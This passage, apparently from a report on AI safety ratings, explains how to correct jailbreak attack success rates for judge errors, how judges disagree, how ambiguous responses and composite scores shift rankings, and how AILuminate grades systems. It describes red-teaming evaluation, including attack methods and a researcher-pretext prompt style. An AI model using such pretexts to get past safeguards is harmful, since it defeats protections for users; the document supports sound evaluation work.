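To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of responses under the rater's written rule. The sample should come from the same system and attacks as the responses being scored, since the judge's errors vary with both. It also needs enough real failures, because TPR is estimated only from those. The bank's estimate uses only 25 real failures, so the true TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

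Most responses to attacks are refusals, so raters often label a larger share of the responses a judge flags than of the rest. They then have to reweight the results. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 real failures among the other 900. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 80% and its false positive rate (FPR) is about 2%. If raters label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses, they will find about 40 real failures among the flagged responses and one among the unflagged. Without reweighting, they would conclude that the TPR is 98% and the FPR 17%.

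The correction can be imprecise even when the sample is sound. Suppose the bank's rater uses the same judge to score responses to 1,000 new goals, without rereading the results, and again measures 15%. The corrected rate is 12.5%. But the FPR estimate comes from 10 errors in 175 acceptable responses, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of about 7% to 16% for the corrected rate.

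The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If a judge flags 55% of real failures and 45% of acceptable responses, a measured ASR of 0.50 gives a corrected rate of 0.50, while a measured ASR of 0.53 gives 0.80. The formula can give a negative rate if the measured ASR is lower than the estimated FPR. A judge this poor needs replacing because the correction cannot make its scores reliable.

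*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. This requires labels only for flagged responses, but it ignores failures the judge missed. For the bank, 20 of 30 flags were right, so this method gives 10% instead of the true 12.5%. Precision also changes with the true failure rate, so a rater can't measure it on a vulnerable system and apply it to a safe one.

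### When judges disagree

Two judges that usually agree can still produce very different scores. Wang and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, to choose a judge for MUSE, their platform for running and scoring attacks. Each model used the same instructions to assign one of five labels to each of the same 190 responses. They agreed on 83.7% of the responses, but GPT-4o labelled 23 (12.1%) as full compliance and GPT-5.2 only nine (4.7%).

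On the narrower question of whether the model had fully complied, the judges disagreed about only 14 responses. In all 14 cases, GPT-4o was the judge that found full compliance, so a rater using it would have reported a full-compliance rate 2.6 times as high.

Wang's team chose GPT-5.2 as the judge, partly because GPT-4o was also generating the attacks and was one of the models under test. A stricter definition of success is not necessarily more accurate, so they checked GPT-5.2's labels against human labels. Of 50 responses that GPT-5.2 labelled as full compliance, people agreed on 29. GPT-5.2 missed only two of the real cases in the sample, which suggests that most of GPT-4o's 14 extra cases were false alarms.

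Judges that agree on direct requests may still disagree on attacks. Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of WildGuard, a classifier from a different family of models. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 responses to direct requests, but on only 62.1% of 290 responses from multi-turn attacks. WildGuard counts many partial answers as harmful, and when Wang's team did the same, agreement on the attack responses rose to 77.9%.

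*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results for automated judges. The researchers ran five types of attack on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a balanced subset of these responses, the four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. In Mu's test, the same classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of responses.

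Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. To save labelling effort, they had people read only responses that a version of StrongReject had already flagged. Every acceptable response in the sample had therefore been wrongly flagged by one judge, and other judges would tend to make the same mistake. People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses to be harmful, or 22% (the paper prints the percentages the wrong way round). A good judge could produce a figure that low if real failures are rare. For example, if 2% of all responses were real failures, and a judge flagged 90% of those and 6% of the acceptable responses, only 23% of the responses it flagged would be real failures.

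So the near-chance accuracy is a poor estimate of these judges' accuracy on all responses. It is better evidence about panels, in which several judges assess each response. A second judge of this kind would have helped little in separating StrongReject's correct detections from its false alarms. For some of the harmful requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. When the other three judges had all misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. Adding judges to a panel therefore helps only if they make different mistakes.

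### Ambiguous answers

Many responses are neither a clear refusal nor a clear failure, and a rater has to decide how to count them. Wang and colleagues report two attack success rates (ASRs): a hard ASR that counts only full compliance, and a soft ASR that also counts incomplete but usable help. Across six models, PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single prompt, had a hard ASR of 74.8% and a soft ASR of 92.9%. Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns, had a hard ASR of 28.5% and a soft ASR of 72.6%. PAIR therefore looks 2.6 times as effective as Crescendo by hard ASR, but only 1.3 times as effective by soft ASR.

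Other raters give ambiguous responses a score between those for harmful and safe ones. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, studied how this affects the scores of small language models, which often produce muddled text. They ran 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five test suites. Four suites use a judge, while the fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias and doesn't need one. A harmful response scores 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1, the same scale HELM Safety uses for its judged tests. SALAD-Bench's judge gives a probability of harm, which the researchers converted to this scale.

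The midpoint means different things in different suites. In AIR-Bench it covers ambiguous or partial answers. In HarmBench it means that the model neither complied nor explicitly refused, which includes gibberish. In Simple Safety Tests it means that the response might be unsafe. The table shows the average share of ambiguous responses across the models.

| Suite | Prompts | Average share ambiguous | Range across models |
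|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 55% | 10% to 92% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 35% | 7% to 81% |
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 29% | 11% to 54% |
| Simple Safety Tests (16 models) | 100 | 6% | not given |

A high share of ambiguous responses can make an incapable model look safe. On AIR-Bench, GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, scores higher (0.59) than Meta's much newer Llama 3.2 3B (0.53). But 69% of GPT-2's responses were ambiguous, compared with 7% of Llama's, so which model ranks higher depends on how the rater scores ambiguous responses.

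| Ambiguous responses count as | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (0) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Halfway (0.5) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Safe (1) | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Left out | 0.77 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 leads if an ambiguous response is scored above about 0.42, and there is no safety reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4. GPT-2 gave fewer harmful answers, 7% against 43%, and someone worried only about misuse might reasonably prefer it. But it explicitly refused only 24% of the prompts, and its low rate of harm is probably due more to incoherence than to caution.

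Shaik and colleagues ranked 16 models under six treatments of ambiguous responses: counting them as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, or leaving them out. They did this with GPT-4o as the judge and again with Llama 3.1 405B. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.44 places with GPT-4o and 4.50 with Llama. On Simple Safety Tests, where few responses were ambiguous, the gap averaged 0.75 places with GPT-4o and 1.19 with Llama.

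The two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, gave the same label to 75% of HarmBench responses and 81% of Simple Safety Tests responses. Most of their disagreements on HarmBench involved the ambiguous label. They contradicted each other, with one choosing harmful and the other safe, on only 4% of HarmBench responses, compared with 11% on Simple Safety Tests. The contradictions on Simple Safety Tests split almost evenly, 92 one way and 85 the other, and largely cancelled out. On HarmBench, Llama labelled 261 responses harmful that GPT-4o labelled safe, while GPT-4o labelled only two harmful that Llama labelled safe. Overall, GPT-4o found 6.8% of HarmBench responses harmful and Llama found 15.6%, a much larger gap than on Simple Safety Tests despite a smaller share of contradictions.

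The researchers argue that ambiguity partly measures capability. Ambiguous labels were more common for responses that were less fluent, less coherent or further from the prompt's subject, and less common for models trained to follow instructions. A statistical model using such features could predict which responses to HarmBench would be ambiguous with about 83% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. The study had no human labels, so it can't show how many ambiguous responses were actually harmful. Its findings also apply mainly to small models, since larger ones had far fewer ambiguous responses on AIR-Bench.

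Shaik and colleagues suggest publishing the share of ambiguous responses, along with an adjusted score that multiplies the average by the share of responses that were not ambiguous. The first suggestion is useful, but the adjusted score penalises vagueness more than harm. On HarmBench, danube2 gave harmful answers to 51% of prompts and GPT-2 Small to 1%, yet danube2 has the higher adjusted score, 0.21 against 0.08. The researchers offer the score only as a diagnostic, and a rater should not use it to rank models by safety. Publishing the harmful, ambiguous and safe shares separately avoids the problem.

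### What a rater should publish about its judge

A reader needs enough information to apply the correction and to see which choices the score depends on. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. Together with the problems above, that suggests the following minimum:

- the rule for what counts as a failure, with examples of borderline cases
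- the judge's model, version, instructions and thresholds, and whether the same model also generated attacks or was under test
- the number of responses with each label, including those that the judge could not or would not assess, and how the score treats ambiguous ones
- the true and false positive rates against human labels for each system and type of attack, with the number of cases behind each rate
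- how the rater chose the responses for labelling, whether it reweighted the results, and how often its human labellers agreed
- the uncorrected score next to any corrected one.

FAR.AI comes close to this for its leaderboard. Its judge consists of three automated evaluators, which assess whether a response complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores reach their thresholds. Timm and colleagues had team members label 600 attempts and then recheck every case where they disagreed with the judge. The judge agreed with the final labels on 89.0% of attempts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the acceptable responses and missed 23.6% of the real failures. Rechecking only disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it, so 89.0% may be slightly too high.

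The judge missed 24.7% of real failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, so its misses should have little effect on a comparison of those two. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber attacks, which makes comparisons between subjects less reliable.

FAR.AI's leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in a subject. At the judge's overall error rates, a measured success rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 98%. In biology, if the judge misses failures equally often for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would be expected to score only about 67% and would usually fall short of the threshold. A low count of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same count in cyber attacks.

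## Combining the results into one number or grade

Once the responses have labels, a rater has several results, such as a failure rate for each type of harm. To turn them into one rating, the rater chooses which results to use as sub-scores, rescales them if necessary, weights them, combines them and sometimes divides the final scale into grades. Statisticians do the same when they rank countries by innovation or competitiveness. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains these steps and what can go wrong in each.

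### Choosing the sub-scores

HELM Safety has a simple composite score built from five tests, which Stanford CRFM described at its launch:

| Test | What the model receives | Items |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer | 58,492 |
| Simple Safety Tests | Short, plainly harmful requests | 100 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, for example for help with fraud or harassment | 321 |
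| Anthropic Red Team | Attempts by testers to draw out harmful behaviour | 38,961 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with unsafe ones | 450 |

HELM Safety's overall score is the plain mean of its scores on five tests, each of which runs from 0 to 1 (safest). The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. For the other four tests, two language models score each response, and HELM Safety averages their scores.

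Stanford chose these five tests to cover six risks named in developers' usage policies, but the tests don't cover the risks equally. Four include violence and only two include fraud, so the choice of tests gives some harms more weight before the rater sets any weights.

A model's rank also depends on which version of a test the rater uses. Stanford ran nine models on HarmBench's plain requests and again with computer-generated jailbreak strings added. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, but unevenly. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.913 to 0.625 and went from second place to fourth, while GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.849 to 0.765 and rose from fourth to second.

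A sub-score should also improve when the system becomes safer, which is easy to get wrong. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve language models on 400 harmful requests each, first on their own and then inside published jailbreak prompts. One of the four sub-scores in its composite score rewards a small gap between a model's attack success rate (ASR) on cybercrime and its ASR on chemical, biological and nuclear topics. Phi-3.5-mini had rates of 30.4% and 27.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B had 21.4% and 10.2%. Llama was safer on both, but it gets only about 70 out of 100 on this sub-score, while the published rates imply about 94 for Phi because its two rates are closer together.

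The Future of Life Institute listed these HELM Safety results in November 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
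| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

### Rescaling

Sub-scores in different units need a common scale before a rater can average them. A popular method is min-max scaling, which gives the worst model in the pool 0 and the best 1:

rescaled score = (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

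Here *x* is the model's sub-score, and "lowest" and "highest" are the lowest and highest sub-scores among the models compared. If a lower value is better, as with an ASR, the rater subtracts the result from 1.

HELM Safety's sub-scores already share a fixed scale, and the OECD handbook advises against rescaling in such cases because it throws away information. Applying min-max scaling anyway shows how much it can distort a rating:

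| Model | Mean of original sub-scores | Mean after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| R1 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Claude and Gemini were 0.06 apart and are now almost level. Gemini and Llama were level and are now 0.25 apart.

Scores are much closer together on some tests than on others. HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while XSTest scores range only from 0.95 to 0.99. Min-max scaling stretches both ranges to fill the whole scale, so a gain of 0.01 on XSTest counts 14.5 times as much as the same gain on HarmBench. Claude's 0.27 lead over Gemini on HarmBench therefore counts for less than Gemini's 0.03 lead on XSTest.

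Stretching a narrow range also magnifies rounding errors and chance variation. If Claude's unrounded XSTest score were 0.956, which rounds to the published 0.96, Gemini would overtake it in the rescaled ranking.

Min-max scores can also shift when a model joins the pool. Suppose a seventh model scores 0.70 on BBQ and falls within the existing range on the other tests. BBQ's range grows from 0.06 to 0.29, so Gemini's rescaled BBQ score rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Gemini's composite rises from 0.71 to 0.79 and overtakes Claude's, which stays at 0.73 because Claude has the best BBQ score, although neither model has changed. This could easily happen, since Stanford found that GPT-4 Turbo models did poorly on BBQ.

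Pal uses min-max scaling from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the twelve models on every sub-score, so its composite is 100, but it still complied with 9.4% of the jailbreak prompts. A buyer who saw only the 100 could easily think the model never failed.

Fixing the two ends of the scale in advance keeps new models from changing it. For a failure rate, the natural ends are 0% and 100%. A rater who instead uses the lowest and highest results in a pool of models can freeze the pool or recalculate every old score whenever the pool changes.

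Some raters instead measure each system against a reference model, as AILuminate does. They must choose whether to compare successes or failures. Claude scores 0.92 on HarmBench, which is 94% of GPT-5's 0.98, so the two look similar. But Claude falls 0.08 short of a perfect score and GPT-5 only 0.02, so Claude's shortfall is four times as large. Comparing shortfalls is more useful for systems that rarely fail, but it magnifies the effect of the judge's false positives.

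Putting different measures on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that groups its tests into eight areas and averages the scores within each. Most scores are the share of responses that pass, but one of the privacy scores is a correlation between the model's answers and human judgments, and one of the bias scores measures how strongly a model's answers depend on the group mentioned in the prompt. The platform converts all of them to percentages. A pass rate of 80% means that one response in five failed, whereas a correlation of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular number of failures. Averaging the two treats a point on one as worth a point on the other, which the rater needs to justify.

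### Weighting

Most composite scores give every sub-score the same weight. The OECD handbook points out that this is still a choice of weights, and that it can hide the lack of any reason for them.

The overall score also depends on whether equal weight goes to each item, each test or each area. HELM Safety weights its five tests equally, so one prompt in Simple Safety Tests counts as much as 585 BBQ questions. Weighting every item equally instead would make BBQ 59% of the score and HarmBench 0.3%, and would raise Grok-4's score from 0.84 to about 0.95. In aiXamine, six tests cover safety alignment and one covers unfamiliar kinds of input. Averaging within each area first, as Deniz and colleagues do, prevents the area with the most tests from dominating the score.

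A sub-score's weight can differ from its influence on the ranking. HarmBench has a weight of 20% in HELM Safety but accounts for about 80% of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4, because the two models have similar scores on the other four tests. In November 2025, all the scores on those four tests were at least 0.92. Stanford had warned in 2024 that high scores might mean the tests were becoming too easy.

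When two sub-scores measure the same thing, it gets double weight. In Pal's composite, one sub-score is the ASR under jailbreak prompts and another is the uplift, which is that rate minus the rate for plain requests. Most of the plain rates are low, so the two sub-scores are nearly the same number. For example, Qwen2.5 72B has an ASR under jailbreaks of 12.6% and an uplift of 10.8 points. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two sub-scores is 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Together they make up half the composite. Based on the published figures, leaving out the uplift would raise the composite score of Mixtral 8x7B, which did badly on both, from about 58 to about 62. Pal acknowledges the double counting and calls the composite "descriptive only".

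Two measures can be highly correlated without counting the same thing twice. The OECD handbook gives the example of a business technology index in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Someone might still want to count both, because they are different achievements. Safety tests that measure different things may also have correlated scores, because a careful developer's models may do well on all of them.

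Correlations calculated from only a few models are also unreliable. Scores on HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests have a correlation of 0.79 across the six models in the table, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.98. One alternative is to base the weights on what the tests contain. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), for example, assigns weights using descriptions of the benchmarks.

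A rater who wants unequal weights can ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the sub-scores. The handbook says that this works for up to about ten or twelve sub-scores, after which the experts struggle to be consistent. When it applied several weighting methods to an index of countries' technological achievement, the weight for patents ranged from 9% to 17%, and South Korea's rank ranged from second to sixth. No method makes the weights objective, so the rater should say whose priorities they reflect. The bank in the earlier example might reasonably give data extraction half the weight, whereas a school would probably care more about harmful requests.

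### Combining

Suppose the sub-scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and their weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ add up to 1. The three main ways to combine them are:

- arithmetic mean: *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ
- geometric mean: *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*w*ₙ
- minimum: the lowest of *s*₁ to *s*ₙ.

Methods of combining results differ in how far a strong result can make up for a weak one. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The first country's geometric mean is 2.14 and its minimum is 1.

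With HELM Safety's sub-scores, the results are closer together:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.66 |
| R1 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.40 |

The arithmetic mean obscures Grok-4's poor result on HarmBench. It scored 0.40, so between a fifth and three fifths of its responses were harmful, depending on how many the judges rated halfway between safe and harmful. A model that complied with every HarmBench request could still average 0.80 if it scored perfectly on the other four tests.

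The geometric mean lowers Grok-4's score only to 0.80. It falls sharply when a sub-score is close to zero, but 0.40 is not low enough. A model with 0.40 on one test and perfect scores on the other four would have a geometric mean of 0.83 and an arithmetic mean of 0.88. The geometric mean still gives a developer more reason than the arithmetic mean to fix the weakest area. If Grok-4 improved by 0.03 on either HarmBench or XSTest, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.006, while its geometric mean would rise by 0.012 for HarmBench and 0.005 for XSTest.

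Using the lowest score as the overall rating keeps a weak result visible, but the other scores then have no effect. Gemini has a higher mean than Llama but a lower minimum, only because it scored 0.01 lower on HarmBench. The minimum also tends to come from the hardest test, so here it is the HarmBench score for every model except GPT-5. It suits a buyer who would reject a system for any one failing, provided the tests are about equally hard.

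Min-max scaling and the geometric mean work badly together. The scaling gives the worst model on each test a zero, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Three of the six models would therefore score zero overall, including Llama 4 Maverick, which came last on BBQ with a respectable 0.93. Qwen2.5 0.5B gets a zero in Pal's composite for the same reason, although it came last on most of the sub-scores. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with one billionth before taking the geometric mean. This makes the calculation possible but barely raises the result, and Llama would still score only about 0.01.

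The same index reports the arithmetic and geometric means side by side. If the two means rank the organisations differently, a reader knows to look for a weak sub-score. For HELM Safety, both means give the same ranking, so publishing the lowest score next to the mean would be more informative.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the arithmetic mean remains the default for combining scores from a suite of tests. It also calculates how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place. The developer starts with the test that offers the largest gain and adds others until the total gain is at least the gap to the leader multiplied by the number of tests in the suite. In a suite of five tests, Gemini's mean is 0.068 below GPT-5's, so Gemini needs a total gain of 0.34. A perfect score on HarmBench would add 0.35, so training on that one test could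 be enough to put Gemini first. Grok-4 would need perfect scores on three tests. Ranking models by their lowest test score instead of their mean would be harder to rig in this case, because Gemini would also need a higher score on BBQ to pass GPT-5.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) argues that a plain average assumes the scores are all of the same kind, and proposes voting rules instead. Each test acts as a voter that ranks the models. GPT-5 would win such a vote, because it beats each other model on more tests than it loses to that model. The rater doesn't need to put the scores on a common scale, because only the order of the models on each test counts. As a result, though, GPT-5's lead of 0.33 over Gemini on HarmBench has no more effect than its lead of 0.01 on BBQ.

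*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) found no consensus on how to turn results from several datasets into one ranking, and compared four rules: the mean, the median, the mean rank, and the number of times a method comes first. The median would be a poor choice for a safety rating because a serious weakness on one test may not affect it. For example, R1's median score on HELM Safety is 0.96, although it scored 0.47 on HarmBench, one of its tests.

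### Cutting the scale into grades

Grades are easier to use than scores, but they exaggerate small differences across a boundary and hide large ones within a grade. Suppose a rater gave an A to HELM Safety averages of 0.90 or more and a B to those from 0.80 up to 0.90. Llama, at 0.906, would get the same grade as GPT-5, at 0.982, and a better one than R1, at 0.866, although Llama's score is closer to R1's. If Llama failed four more of the 100 prompts in Simple Safety Tests, its average would fall to 0.898 and its grade to a B.

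Chance can also change a grade. The bank's assistant got a B with 87.9, but its data-extraction rate could be off by about 5 points through chance alone. That sub-score has half the weight, so the composite could be from 85.4 to 90.4, and the top of that range is an A. A rater can publish the range next to the grade, or mark systems whose range crosses a grade boundary.

Other raters set boundaries by rank, for example by giving the top 5% of systems the highest grade. The OECD handbook warns that this forces systems into different grades even when their scores barely differ. A system can also lose its grade because its competitors improved. Fixed boundaries avoid both problems but need a justification, such as the highest failure rate the buyer could tolerate.

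A rater can also require both a minimum average and a minimum for each sub-score. If an A required an average of at least 0.90 and no sub-score below 0.80, only GPT-5 and Claude would qualify. The grade would still reflect every test, but high scores on four easy tests could not make up for failure on a hard one. However, the rater must also choose a second boundary, which can be just as arbitrary as the first.

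### Testing how much the choices matter

Many of these choices are debatable, so the handbook recommends a sensitivity analysis. The rater varies choices such as which sub-scores to use and how to rescale, weight and combine them, then reports how the ranking changes.

A small analysis of HELM Safety can combine the sub-scores in four ways: the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum, and the arithmetic mean after min-max scaling. Applying each method to all five tests, and then leaving out one test at a time, gives 24 versions of the rating.

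| Model | Rank by arithmetic mean | Range of ranks in 24 versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| R1 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 6 |

Grok-4 ranks last in every version, so its position doesn't depend on how the rater combines these tests. Gemini ranks anywhere from first to fourth. It ranks first in two versions, which both use min-max scaling and leave out either HarmBench or Simple Safety Tests. Those first places are weak evidence that Gemini is the safest model, because they depend on differences of a few hundredths that min-max scaling has enlarged.

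The analysis has to vary the choices together. If the rater starts from the plain mean of all five tests and changes only one choice at a time, Gemini comes third or fourth. It comes first only when the rater both rescales the scores and drops a test.

A rater can also measure which choice matters most. The share of the variation that is due to one choice alone is

*S* = variance of the average ranks for each option / variance of all the ranks.

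Gemini's average rank over the six selections of tests is 3.0 under each of the two means, 3.7 under the minimum and 2.2 under min-max scaling. The variance of these four averages is 0.28 and the variance of all 24 ranks is 0.62, so the choice of method alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in rank. By the same calculation, the selection of tests accounts for 21%. The remaining third comes from particular combinations of method and tests.

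A real rating involves too many choices to try every combination, so the OECD handbook samples many combinations at random and reports each country's median rank with the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks. In its technology index, countries moved by almost three places on average from their original ranks, and those in the middle moved most. The method of combining the indicators had the largest effect on the ranks. South Korea came fifth by arithmetic mean and 16th by geometric mean. The ranks varied much less once the analysis fixed that method, which is a good reason to choose it on principle before seeing the results.

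Rescaling hardly affected the technology index but matters a lot for HELM Safety, so a rater can't assume that a choice with little effect on one rating will have little effect on another. The analysis can also account for errors in the data if, in each random draw, the rater replaces every sub-score with a value from within its margin of error. The range of ranks then reflects both chance and the rater's choices. Even a narrow range wouldn't show that the tests measure safety, because every version of the rating relies on the same tests.

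## How published ratings of language models are built

HELM Safety is easy to recalculate because it is a plain mean of published sub-scores. Five other ratings that buyers may come across are more complicated: AILuminate, RiskRubric, F5's CASI, Enkrypt AI's safety rating and the AI Safety Index. To interpret any of them, a buyer needs to know what the rater tests, which prompts it uses, who judges the responses, how it combines the results, and how much of this an outsider can check.

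### AILuminate

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark rates the safety of general-purpose chat systems, and it counts filters and settings as part of the system under test. A filter can change the grade. In the first results, published in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the model Mistral Large got a grade of Fair through its programming interface and Good with a filter on its output.

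Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how version 1.0 works. It covers twelve hazards in three groups:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice (election, financial, health, legal) |

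For most of the crimes, a response may describe the subject but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. Specialised advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, even if the advice is wrong. An assistant that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and adds "ask your doctor" would usually pass, so a buyer worried about wrong medical answers needs a different test.

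Three suppliers wrote the prompts, which imitate two kinds of user. The naive user asks for harmful material directly, and the knowledgeable user tries a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each test consists of one prompt and one response. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted their attacks to a particular model would succeed much more often.

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. A practice set of the same size comes from the same pool, and MLCommons publishes a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request.

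The judge is a panel of language models. Some are safety classifiers with extra training for this benchmark, and others are general models with written instructions. Three people labelled each response used in the extra training, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models are on the panel or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise use the same panel as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

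The overall result is the percentage of responses that the panel flags. Since every hazard has the same number of prompts, 120 pieces of advice without a disclaimer count as much as 120 responses that help someone build a weapon. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a buyer can tell these two cases apart.

To turn the percentage into a grade, MLCommons divides it by the percentage for a reference:

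relative ratio = system's violation rate / reference's violation rate.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

The reference comes from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). MLCommons uses the higher of their two violation rates, so at least two small open models get a Good or better.

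This choice made the first grades more generous. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, got a Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference rate, which must have come from another model. If MLCommons had used Gemma's rate as the reference instead, that other model would have had at least twice the reference rate and dropped from Good to Fair or Poor.

### How an unchanged model can lose a grade

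Suppose an assistant gives violating responses to 480 of the 12,000 prompts, a rate of 4.0%. The best two small open models have rates of 2.0% and 3.0%, so the reference rate is 3.0%. The assistant's rate is 1.33 times the reference rate, and its grade is Good.

A new open model is then released with a rate of 2.2%. The best two models now have rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, so the reference rate falls to 2.2%.

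| System | Violation rate | Reference at 3.0% | Reference at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 4.0% | 1.33, Good | 1.82, Fair |
| A safer competitor | 1.4% | 0.47, Very Good | 0.64, Good |
| The former reference model | 3.0% | 1.00, Good | 1.36, Good |

The assistant's responses have not changed, but it would now need fewer than 396 violations to be graded Good. Its competitor also loses a grade.

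Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. A rising standard makes sense if the aim is to press developers to keep up with what is achievable. But a buyer who can tolerate only a certain failure rate needs to know the system's rate, or at least which version of the benchmark the grade is based on. MLCommons ties every official score to a particular version.

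MLCommons describes a Good rating as both "competitive" and the "minimum acceptable level of safety". The ratio supports only the first description, because it compares the system with other models, and whether 4% is acceptable depends on what the system is for.

### The effect of AILuminate's judge on its grades

Ghosh and colleagues combined the panel's verdicts to miss few real violations and get repeatable results, accepting many false alarms. They consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty. They argue that it affects the grades much less than the raw rates, because the judge also raises false alarms on the reference models.

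Dividing by the reference removes only part of the problem. Suppose the judge catches 95% of real violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses, whichever system it assesses. These error rates are invented, but the formula for expected attack success rates applies to violation rates too:

| System | True rate | True ratio and grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
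| Reference | 4.0% | 1.00 | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| Safer system | 1.0% | 0.25, Very Good | 3.9% | 0.59, Good |
| Less safe system | 12.0% | 3.00, Poor | 14.0% | 2.10, Fair |

False alarms add nearly the same amount to every rate, which pulls the ratios towards 1. This makes good systems look worse than they are and bad ones look better, even though the same judging standard applies to all of them.

To get the top grade, Excellent, a system can have at most 12 flagged responses out of 12,000. Even a perfectly safe system would usually miss this grade if the judge wrongly flagged more than one acceptable response in a thousand. No system in the first results got an Excellent, and wrongly flagged responses may be part of the reason.

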